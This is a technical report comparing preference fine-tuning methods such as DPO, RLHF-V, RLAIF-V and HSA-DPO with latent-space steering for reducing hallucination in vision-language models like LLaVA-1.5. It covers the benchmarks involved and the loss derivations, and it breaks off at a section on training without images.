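# Preference fine-tuning and latent-space steering against hallucination in vision-language models, compared by what they change inside the model

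## How vision-language models work and how their hallucinations are measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a written prompt and writes text in reply, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a longer description. Such models often describe things that are not in the image. For example, a model describing a photograph of a desk with a laptop and a cup may also mention a mouse that isn't there. Researchers call this a hallucination, and the term covers any statement in the answer that the image contradicts or does not support. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check the answers of leading models of the time and found that even GPT-4V, OpenAI's model, hallucinated in 45.9% of its responses. These errors matter most when somebody acts on the description, as in the paper's examples of autonomous driving and guiding visually impaired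 people. Newer models still hallucinate. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five open models deliberately hard yes/no questions about objects and found hallucination rates between 12.6% and 15.9%.

This report compares two ways to reduce hallucination in vision-language models. Preference fine-tuning trains the model further on pairs of better and worse answers, which changes its weights. Latent-space steering leaves the weights alone and adds fixed vectors to the model's activations while it runs. Following a single image through the network helps show what each method changes.

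### From pixels to words

LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is a convenient example. Researchers have tested both preference fine-tuning and latent-space steering methods on its successor, LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA has three parts.

In LLaVA, an image first passes through a vision encoder called CLIP, a network trained on a large collection of images paired with captions. The version in LLaVA-1.5 takes an image 336 pixels square and cuts it into patches 14 pixels square, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. It computes a feature vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. These vectors are the wrong size for the language model, so a projector converts them. In LLaVA-1.5, as *OnceSelect* (2026) describes, the projector is a small two-layer network that turns each feature vector into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The original LLaVA used a single matrix W instead,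 so the projected features are H = W·Z, where Z is the visual features.

The language decoder, a language model called Vicuna, receives the result. From here on the image patches are entries in a sequence, just like words. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) writes the sequence out: the first part of the instruction, then all the visual tokens, then the rest of the instruction. (A token is one entry in the sequence; for text, a word or a piece of a word.) The decoder writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is a product:

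p(answer | image, prompt) = p(x₁ | image, prompt) × p(x₂ | image, prompt, x₁) × p(x₃ | image, prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

Each token the decoder generates becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so a false word early in a description is context for everything after it.

Both the encoder and the decoder are stacks of layers. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers in its encoder and 32 in its decoder, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each layer takes one vector per token and returns an updated one, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Within a layer, attention heads working in parallel first move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights that sum to one and uses them to mix in information from other tokens. In the encoder a head can draw on any patch, while in the decoder it can draw only on the current token and those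 before it. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the decoder turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

So in a model of this design, information about the image reaches the next word only through the decoder's attention heads. Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the five models that Liu, Zhong and colleagues studied, instead brings the image in through cross-attention layers, which make up 8 of its 40 layers, so a finding about LLaVA's architecture may not apply to it.

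LLaVA's encoder, from CLIP, and its decoder, Vicuna, had already been trained separately. Liu, Li and colleagues first trained the projector alone, then the projector and the decoder together, and kept the encoder frozen throughout. Language models generated the 158,000 instruction examples for the second stage from captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, without access to the images.

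### Where a false statement can come from

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, sort hallucinations into three types. In an object hallucination, the model mentions something that isn't in the image. In an attribute hallucination, it gives a real object the wrong property, such as calling a blue car red. In a relation hallucination, it misstates how objects are related, such as saying a cup is under the table when it is on top. Human annotators for *RLHF-V* corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts and found all three types. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrected segments, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5% and attributes 10.0%. Most of the benchmarks below measure almost only object hallucinations, so they miss more than half of what the annotators corrected.

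The causes are less settled than the types. Researchers point to three places in the network.

Hallucinations can start in the encoder, when visual features are unstable. If a little noise in the picture shifts the feature vector for a small grey shape beside a laptop, the decoder may write "mouse" for one copy of the image and nothing for the next. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) added several kinds of noise to images and measured how much each visual feature varied. Most features barely changed, but about 15% varied considerably. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, while noise without averaging tended to increase it. This is decent evidence that the quality of the visual features affects hallucination, but it doesn't show how many errors on ordinary, clean photographs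 come from unstable features.

Hallucinations can also arise in the decoder's attention. The image features may be accurate, but the attention heads may give them little weight, so the decoder continues the text as if there were no image. For example, after three sentences about a picnic, it may mention a basket whether or not the image shows one, because text about picnics often mentions baskets.

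This is closely tied to the language prior, the decoder's tendency to write what is usual in text, whatever the image shows. In the classic example, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a captioning model described a picture as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, but there was no fork. A classifier working from the image alone proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language model working from the preceding words alone ranked "fork" first. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in larger samples. It compared the objects that four models hallucinated with the object counts in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs that is the source of much of the training data. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most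 frequent in COCO. In pictures of dining tables, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table.

Weak attention and a strong prior are hard to tell apart from a model's output, since both produce the same invented fork. There may also be other causes. Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that the components that carry visual evidence on correctly answered questions push towards the false answer on incorrectly answered ones. They conclude that the visual evidence is present in those cases, but the prior has distorted the components that carry it. When they damped a separate set of components linked to object errors, relation errors fell by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, while attribute errors fell noticeably in only two. Attribute errors, such as a wrong colour, may therefore have a different cause from invented objects, and a remedy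 for one may not help with the other.

### Changing the weights or changing the hidden states

Preference fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same from one input to the next. The training data consists of preference pairs: two answers to the same image and prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones, measured against a frozen copy of the model. After training, the model uses the changed weights for every image and prompt, including prompts unrelated to hallucination.

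Steering replaces a token's hidden state h at some layer with h + αd, where d is a direction that the researchers computed beforehand and α is a strength that they choose. Liu, Ye and colleagues derive their directions from 50 example images with captions, and add one set in the encoder and another in the decoder. The addition is repeated in every run, and setting α to zero restores the original model exactly. The direction d is the same for every input image.

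### CHAIR: counting false objects in captions

To find out whether either method works, one has to count hallucinations. The oldest measure in common use is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, by Rohrbach and colleagues. It takes the model's caption, picks out the words for 80 object categories in COCO (with a synonym list, so that "player" counts as a person), and checks each against the objects known to be in the picture. Two scores come out:

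- CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one false object ÷ all captions
- CHAIRᵢ = false object mentions ÷ all object mentions

Suppose a model writes "A man sits on a bench with a dog, a backpack and a bicycle", but the image contains no dog. One of the five objects it names is absent, which is enough for the caption to count as hallucinated, and 20% of its object mentions are false.

Suppose the picture contains eight labelled objects. The caption correctly names four of them, so its coverage is 50%. Had the model written only "A man sits on a bench", it would have got a perfect score of zero on both measures, with a coverage of 25%. CHAIR's best-known weakness is that a model can improve its score by saying less. Careful papers therefore also report coverage, usually called recall. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does so for this reason.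 *Attention Reallocation* (2025), which tests a way of shifting attention inside the decoder, compares methods at matched CHAIR scores and at matched F1, a score that falls when a caption leaves objects out.

Longer captions can raise CHAIRₛ a great deal even if the model is no worse at describing any single object. If each mention had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption with five mentions would contain an error 23% of the time, and one with fifteen mentions 54% of the time. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image". The original LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average, and its CHAIRₛ rose from 32.7 to 62.7. The change also affected how models ranked, with LLaVA's CHAIRᵢ slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's under the first prompt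 and slightly higher under the second.

### POPE, AMBER and MMHal-Bench

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to get around these problems. The model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random (random), from the most frequent objects in the dataset (popular), or from the objects that most often occur together with those in the image (adversarial). *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the full set as 500 images from each of three datasets, with six questions per image in each of the three settings, for a total of 27,000 questions.

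The three draws are a rough test of the language prior. Liu, Ye and colleagues report that the accuracy of unmodified LLaVA-1.5 drops from 83.5% on random questions to 80.0% on popular and 76.0% on adversarial ones. Papers also report F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that get a yes). F1 can be misleading here because a model that always answers yes scores 66.7 despite being right only half the time. The original LLaVA, which answered yes to 95% of the random questions, scored 68.7.

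POPE's yes/no questions cannot show how a model behaves when it writes at length, and Yu and colleagues left such tests out of their evaluation for that reason. Their objection is fair, because hallucinations can appear well into a description, as the picnic basket does in the fourth sentence.

AMBER addresses the silence problem directly. Its generative part asks for descriptions and reports four numbers, as *CHiP* (2025) lists them: CHAIR, for false mentions; Hal, the share of responses with any hallucination; Cog, which tracks false objects that people would also expect in the scene; and Cover, the share of the objects in the image that the response mentions. Cover can change how models compare. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, the smaller RLHF-V model hallucinates in 25.1% of its responses and GPT-4V in 30.7%, but RLHF-V covers only 46.1% of the objects, against GPT-4V's 67.1%.

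MMHal-Bench tests more than objects, with 96 questions of eight types, including attributes, counting, comparisons, spatial relations and things that do not exist. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 for informativeness and truth, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination. With only 96 questions, a single answer shifts the hallucination rate by about a percentage point. GPT-4 grades using a reference answer and a few object labels. Yu and colleagues found these labels too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they used human judges to detect them. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 generally gives higher grades than GPT-4.

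### Tests of general ability

Researchers often use three tests to check whether a model that hallucinates less has become worse at everything else. LLaVA-Bench tests conversation, detailed description and reasoning, and GPT-4 scores the answers against a reference. It has two small sets, which *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports as 90 questions on 30 COCO images and 60 questions on 24 more varied ones. MM-Vet uses open questions that need several skills at once, such as reading a price tag and doing a sum with it. MME covers a wide range of perception and reasoning tasks, mostly with yes/no questions. Some papers report only its hallucination subset, which *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes as existence, count, position and colour. That subset doesn't measure the model's other abilities.

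### Why scores from different papers do not line up

Papers on both families mostly publish CHAIR scores, but these are not directly comparable because the two groups usually run different tests. Papers on preference training usually use Object HalBench, which applies the CHAIR idea to 300 test items with eight different prompts. Papers on steering usually draw 500 images from COCO at random and use a single prompt. For unmodified LLaVA-1.5, Yu and colleagues report hallucinations in 46.3% of responses and 22.6% of object mentions on Object HalBench, while Liu, Ye and colleagues report 51.0% and 15.2% on 500 COCO images. The rate per response is higher on COCO but the rate per object mention is lower, so no simple correction converts scores from one test to the other.

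Papers run even the 500-image version differently. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) words the prompt differently and allows 512 tokens per caption. Liu, Ye and colleagues give a limit of 512 tokens in one place and 64 in another, but their captions average around 100 words, which is too long for a 64-token limit, so the main results must use 512. *Continual SFT* uses 1,000 images and five prompts and averages the two CHAIR scores into one. Papers also differ over which objects count as present. Rohrbach and colleagues combined COCO's object labels with the objects people mentioned in their captions, and found that using either source alone inflates the hallucination rate, but *Exploring Causes* describes a version that uses only the labels.

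Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the papers use the same benchmark. On adversarial POPE, unmodified LLaVA-1.5 has an F1 of 84.5 in Xiao and colleagues' table and 76.5 in Liu, Ye and colleagues'. Model size, decoding settings or the choice of questions could each account for some of that 8-point gap, which is larger than the 5.7 points that steering added to the second figure. A method's score is therefore informative mainly when compared with the unmodified model's score in the same paper, under the same prompt and token limit.

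## Training experiments with fine-grained human and AI feedback

Most of the preference fine-tuning experiments below use DPO, or a small variation on it, as the loss. They differ mainly in how the researchers decide which answer is better, and in whether they judge whole answers or individual sentences, phrases or claims.

### The DPO loss in steps

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO for text-only language models as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, people compare pairs of answers, and researchers train a reward model to predict those judgements. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

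The derivation starts with an assumption about the judges. Suppose every answer y to an image and prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With y₊ for the chosen answer and y₋ for the rejected one:

P(y₊ preferred to y₋) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

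The next step is to say what the trained model π should achieve. It should earn a high average reward without moving too far from the frozen reference model π_ref, because the reward is only reliable for text like the text that people judged:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

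π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model can give only two answers about a picture of a desk. An accurate description has probability 0.4 and reward 1, and one that adds a mouse has probability 0.6 and reward 0. With β = 1, the probability of the accurate answer rises to 0.64, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 0.83, because a smaller β lets the model move further from where it started.

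In a real model Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Only the difference between two rewards matters, and both answers respond to the same image and prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the model's own probabilities. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and asking for the weights that make the observed preferences most likely gives the DPO loss:

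L = −log σ(β × [R(y₊) − R(y₋)]), where R(y) = log[π_θ(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)]

R(y) is the answer's log-ratio, so a value of +2 means the answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model in the formula takes over its role.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the same strength:

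push = β × σ(−β × [R(y₊) − R(y₋)])

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, and with β = 0.1 the push is 0.05. Suppose the chosen answer later has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The margin is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, σ(−0.5) is 0.378, and the push falls to 0.038. Pairs the model already separates well therefore count for less. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

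The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, although in the first case the chosen answer has become less probable than it was under the reference model. DPO can therefore strengthen the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one without making the model more likely to write the chosen answer.

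The basic case for fine-grained feedback is that it focuses the training signal on the hallucination. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and plain DPO gives every token equal weight. If two people describe the same desk independently, their descriptions will differ in wording, order and length, and one may also mention a mouse that isn't there. Most of the training signal then has nothing to do with the mouse. If the two answers are instead word-for-word identical up to the mouse, every token before it has the same log-ratio in both and cancels out.

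### Human corrections of single segments

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct answers instead of ranking them. Two answers are hard to rank when they contain different errors, such as an invented chair in one and a misread clock in the other, and the preferred answer still contains an error. The annotators changed only the wrong segments. The corrected text became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. The roughly 1,400 corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

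The training loss, which they call dense DPO, gives the corrected segments extra weight. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average:

score = [sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens] ÷ N

Both sums add token log-probabilities. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which stops longer answers from gaining an advantage. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5, so if 10 of 80 tokens are in corrected segments, those 10 carry 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%.

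Training Muffin, a model with a 13-billion-parameter decoder, took less than an hour on eight GPUs. On Object HalBench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. Human judges also checked answers to 146 prompts for errors of every kind, and the share with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract is the relative drop in object errors in that human evaluation, from 33.6% to 21.9%.

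Half of this improvement came from the recipe's ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images with human answers, rather than from the preference pairs. That step alone lowered the human-judged rate from 74.7% to 65.1%. The extra weight on corrected segments made little difference. Plain DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5%, or three more faulty answers out of 146 than the full recipe. There is stronger evidence for the corrections themselves. With only 200 of them, the model hallucinated about as often as it did after training on ten times as many whole-answer rankings from LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project.

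### AI judgements on separate claims

Human correction is slow, and people would have to repeat it for each new model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the annotators with an open model. Their method samples several answers to the same prompt from the model in training, changing only the random seed. A language model then splits each answer into separate factual claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A second vision-language model estimates from the image the probability of yes and of no. Each answer loses one point for every claim where no is more probable, and the higher-scoring answer in a pair becomes the chosen one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues also dropped pairs with a very short chosen answer until chosen and rejected answers differed in average length by less than a word,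 so that the model could not learn simply to write less.

LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained with DPO on feedback covering 4,000 instructions. The process was repeated with fresh answers from the updated model, for four rounds in total. The share of its answers containing hallucinations on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, below the 12.6% of the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, which had labelled its answers. On the 146 human-judged prompts from RLHF-V, its hallucination rate fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. In another run, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM labelled its own answers, and its rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. A model can apparently catch errors in single claims even when it makes those errors itself in longer answers.

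Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the resulting preference pairs when the labeller split answers into claims and scored each one, but with only 66.7% when it scored whole answers. The model trained on claim scores hallucinated in 20.6% of its answers, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on whole-answer scores.

A comparison with an older dataset is harder to interpret. For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V judge whole answers from a range of models to more than 82,000 instructions. Evaluators agreed with 92.3% of the resulting preference pairs, nearly as many as for the separate claims. Yet LLaVA-1.5 still hallucinated in 37.9% of its answers after training on the same amount of this data. The four-point difference in label quality seems too small to explain the 17-point difference in hallucination rate.

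The source of the answers may be the reason. In a further test on RLHF-V's prompts, Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of its own answers and got a rate of 10.1%. When they kept the rejected answers but used RLHF-V's human-corrected texts as the chosen ones, the rate was 25.7%, although the human texts were more accurate. The original RLHF-V pairs gave 28.5%. None of the answers in that dataset came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the chosen texts differed from the model's own in style as well as accuracy, and DPO rewards any difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs of on-policy answers, which the model being trained wrote itself, largely remove the difference in style. The result also suggests that the most accurate chosen answer is not always the best one to train on.

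*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) made the feedback finer in a different way and kept the older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT broke each part of a sentence into facts about objects, attributes and relations, and LLaVA-1.5 checked each fact against the image. Jing and Du used these labels on 3,500 COCO images to train three reward models, one for each type of error. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on another 14,000 images with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, penalizing the model at the end of each faulty part of a sentence.

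A false object appeared in 22.0% of the original LLaVA's captions and 6.2% of the trained model's. Very little of that difference comes from the feedback, because Jing and Du's model already had a rate of 7.0% without any reinforcement learning. The captions had also become much shorter, from an average length of 216.0 to 60.2 by the paper's count, which lowers CHAIR by itself. The MMHal-Bench results are stronger evidence that the feedback helps. Hallucinations appeared in 67% of answers without reinforcement learning, 60% with a single coarse reward model, and 36% with the three separate ones.

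### Pairs without an outside judge

Recent work asks how much outside feedback the method needs at all. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, used none. The chosen answer is simply what the model wrote, mistakes included. To make the rejected answer, the model damages its own text:

1. A program lists the objects in all the model's answers and counts which ones appear together.
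2. It picks some sentences to replace, 20% of them by default, favouring those near the end of the answer, where hallucinations are more common.
3. For each one, it picks an object that often appears alongside the objects in the rest of the answer but that the answer doesn't mention.
4. The model, without access to the image, continues a phrase such as "A mouse appears", and the result replaces the original sentence.

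The false sentences therefore come from the language prior by design. DPO only compares answers, so the chosen one doesn't have to be correct, as long as the rejected one is worse. The risk is that the object from step 3 may really be in the picture, in which case the pair trains the model against a true statement.

Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 23,000 of these pairs, which cut the share of captions with a hallucination from 51.0% to 38.1% on their CHAIR test. Three rounds with fresh pairs lowered it to 31.7%. They replaced fewer sentences in each round, making the two answers in a pair harder to tell apart. A single round on 130,000 pairs brought the share down to 23.2%. RLAIF-V, which uses an outside labeller, did slightly better on the same test, at 20.8%, with far fewer instructions.

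Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, used an object detector to judge answers. The model writes two answers, the detector lists the objects in the image, and the answer with the lower CHAIRᵢ becomes the chosen one. After discarding ties, they had 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank matrix to add to them.

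On Object HalBench, 47.4% of the unmodified model's answers contained a hallucination. After training, this fell to 20.1% with β = 0.5, 13.1% with β = 0.3 and 8.6% with β = 0.2. This matches the derivation, in which a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. Lowering β also reduced coverage slightly.

The training signal in this experiment is nearly the same as the test, with the same formula and the same COCO categories, so the model may have learned to be careful about those categories in particular. AMBER is a partial check because it uses different images and annotations. The model's hallucination rate on AMBER also fell, from 35.0% to 14.7% with β = 0.2, so the improvement isn't limited to the COCO tests. But AMBER's descriptive part also measures object hallucinations, and a judge that only checks object names cannot correct a wrong colour or position.

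### HSA-DPO: from sentence labels to rewritten answers

Xiao and colleagues combined several of these ideas in hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO). GPT-4 and GPT-4V label a small set of answers, and a cheaper model learns to imitate the labels, then helps produce the preference pairs in bulk.

The target model first writes answers that are likely to contain errors. Some are detailed descriptions of images from Visual Genome, a dataset with annotations listing the objects in each image and their positions, attributes and relations. Others answer reasoning questions from the VLFeedback project. GPT-4 labels the descriptions without seeing the images, using the Visual Genome annotations, which Xiao and colleagues considered more reliable than the image alone. GPT-4V labels the reasoning answers by looking at the images. According to *RLAIF-V*, the labelled set contains about 6,000 descriptions.

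Each sentence receives a type (object, attribute or relationship), an explanation, a severity score and a reason for that score. Correct sentences score 0. A score of 1 means an error in a minor detail that barely affects the overall picture, 2 means a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable, and 3 means an error that fundamentally changes the reader's understanding of the scene, such as a wholly invented element.

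Xiao and colleagues then trained a detector on these labels by fine-tuning InternVL-Chat-Plus, an open vision-language model, with LoRA. On a set of segments they had labelled by hand, the detector found 89% of the hallucinations, and about 88% of the segments it flagged were real hallucinations. GPT-4V, with two examples in its prompt, found 99%, but only 60% of the segments it flagged were real hallucinations because it flagged nearly everything. The detector identified the type of error correctly in 74.3% of cases, against 40.6% for GPT-4V. It still misses roughly one hallucination in nine, and these pass into the next step.

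In the rewriting step, the detector goes through a new answer sentence by sentence and lists the problems. LLaVA-1.5-13B, without any training for this task, receives the answer and the list and writes a corrected version. The corrected version becomes the chosen answer, and the original becomes the rejected one. This stage needs no human labels or image annotations, so the pipeline can run on any image.

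### Weighting the loss by severity

Plain DPO treats an answer with a slightly wrong colour and an answer with an invented person alike. Xiao and colleagues wanted the invented person to count for more. They average the severity scores over all the sentences in the rejected answer, including the zeros, and multiply the rejected term by the result, S:

L = −log σ(β × [R(y₊) − S × R(y₋)])

The push on the rejected answer now also includes the factor S. The table below uses the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one.

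| Average severity S | Margin | Push on the chosen answer | Push on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as plain DPO) | 0.50 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

The formula penalises a rejected answer more strongly than plain DPO only when the answer's average severity is above 1. An average of 2 increases the push on the rejected answer from 0.038 to 0.062, as intended, but it requires moderate errors in every sentence or major ones in most of them. One serious mistake in a mostly correct description isn't enough. If one sentence out of five invents a person, a major error with a score of 3, and the other four are correct, the average is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 and the push is 0.024, weaker than in plain DPO. Severe errors still count for more than mild ones in answers of equal length, as a single minor error in five sentences would give a push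 of only 0.009. Xiao and colleagues divide by the number of sentences so that long answers don't get high scores just for being long, but this also dilutes the effect of a single serious error.

The factor also affects the text that both answers share before the first correction. In plain DPO this text cancels out of the loss, but here it cancels only when S is exactly 1. If S is 0.6, training raises the probability of the shared opening, much as ordinary fine-tuning on correct text would, and if S is 2, training lowers it, even if every word is true. The Z(x) terms from the derivation also stop cancelling, so the loss no longer follows from the original assumption about how judges choose. The severity weight is a rule of thumb added to DPO and does more than rank errors by importance, though this doesn't mean that it works badly in practice.

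### Results, ablations and costs

For LLaVA-1.5, HSA-DPO reduced the share of Object HalBench answers with a hallucination from 46.3% to 5.3%, and the share of false object mentions from 22.6% to 3.2%. On AMBER, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 13.4%. Scores on question-answering tests barely changed, rising from 84.5 to 84.9 on adversarial POPE and from 2.42 to 2.61 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench. The method mainly improved long descriptions, which make up a large part of its training data. It also reduced the Object HalBench rate of Qwen-VL-Chat, a model from another developer, from 36.0% to 11.0%.

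The paper's abstract reports reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, but the results table implies relative reductions of about 89% and 63%, so the absolute rates are safer to quote. Both starting values on Object HalBench match those from Yu and colleagues and may come from that earlier paper rather than a new measurement, though a fall of 41 points is far too large for this to matter much.

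Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which were responsible for the results. In the table, severity is GPT-4V's rating of the remaining errors on the 0 to 3 scale.

| Version | Object HalBench, answers | Object HalBench, mentions | AMBER, answers | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 3.2% | 13.4% | 0.60 |
| Without the severity weight (plain DPO) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 15.5% | 0.65 |
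| With coarse GPT-4V feedback | 17.0% | 8.9% | 27.3% | 0.67 |
| Without the detector | 42.1% | 20.3% | 32.4% | 0.79 |

The detector matters most. Without it, LLaVA has to rewrite the answer with no indication of what is wrong, and training on the resulting pairs is only slightly better than no training. This makes sense because a model that could find its own mistakes while rewriting would probably have made fewer of them. Rewriting a whole answer is also much harder than answering questions about one claim at a time, as in RLAIF-V.

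The coarse version is a less exact test because it replaces the detector's feedback with GPT-4V's, which changes the judge as well as the level of detail. It is three times worse than the full method on Object HalBench, but some of that gap could come from GPT-4V's tendency to flag correct statements.

The severity weight contributes little. Nearly all of the improvement comes from good preference pairs, and plain DPO is enough to make use of them. Adding the weight lowers the rate from 6.7% to 5.3%, a difference of about four answers in 300, and each figure has a sampling error of around 1.4 percentage points. The effect may well be real, because all four measures improve and the same happens with Qwen-VL-Chat, where plain DPO gives 14.3% and HSA-DPO 11.0%. But the weight was supposed to reduce the worst errors first, and average severity only fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

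On AMBER, the trained LLaVA-1.5 improved most on questions about whether objects exist and how many there are, and only slightly on questions about relations and actions. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the training pairs contain too few relation errors, and that these errors are also harder to fix.

Xiao and colleagues estimate that 16,000 preference pairs would cost $4,800 with human annotators, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $600 with their own pipeline. Producing a pair takes a person at least 20 seconds, GPT-4V 8 seconds and the pipeline 5 seconds, once the pipeline has been trained for 5.7 hours. The low cost is useful because results kept improving with more data. With 8,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5 already had a lower hallucination rate on Object HalBench than GPT-4V, which scored 13.6%.

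### Different internal changes behind the same score

These experiments are strong evidence that preference training reduces false object mentions, since it did so with human, AI and automatic judges and for several base models. But they all measure the text the model writes, and very different changes inside the model could produce the same text.

In the earlier example of the desk without a mouse, training might lower the probability of "mouse" at that point in the description from 30% to 10%, a log-ratio of log(0.1 ÷ 0.3) = −1.1. The decoder may now draw more on the image patches beside the laptop, in which case "mouse" will stay probable in a picture that has one. Or "mouse" may have become less probable after any mention of a laptop, whatever the image shows. The DPO loss for this pair and the CHAIR score for this caption are the same either way. The difference would show up only in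 pictures with a real mouse, which the model might fail to mention in the second case. HSA-DPO slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's coverage on AMBER, as one would expect if the model had become more reluctant to name objects, but such a small drop could have other causes.

Yu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They measured how much more often models hallucinate common objects in scenes where those objects usually appear, such as a person in a street, than across all images. The average increase was 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.7 points for RLHF-V. They concluded that training on corrections teaches a model the limits of reasonable generalisation.

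In relative terms, though, the two models' rates rise by almost the same amount, a little over 40%. Averaged over the four scenes in the test, LLaVA-1.5's rate rises from 21.8% to 31.0%, and RLHF-V's from 3.9% to 5.6%. RLHF-V makes far fewer errors overall, but its remaining errors depend on the scene about as much as LLaVA-1.5's do. One would expect this if training had made the model more cautious about objects in general but left its associations between objects and scenes in place. The comparison isn't clean, because RLHF-V started from Muffin, which the test doesn't include. A more direct experiment would change the image in the training pairs, keep the text the same, and see whether the result of the training changes.

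## Training experiments that test whether the model learns from the image

Differences between the chosen and rejected text may be enough to lower the DPO loss, even though every preference pair includes an image. For example, if the chosen descriptions are usually plainer and name fewer objects, the model can learn to write that way for every image without getting better at recognizing what the image shows.

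### Training without the images

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the training images matter. They trained two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a collection of GPT-4V judgements on answers from 12 models. They trained one copy with the images and the other on the same text alone. On MMHal-Bench, the copy trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

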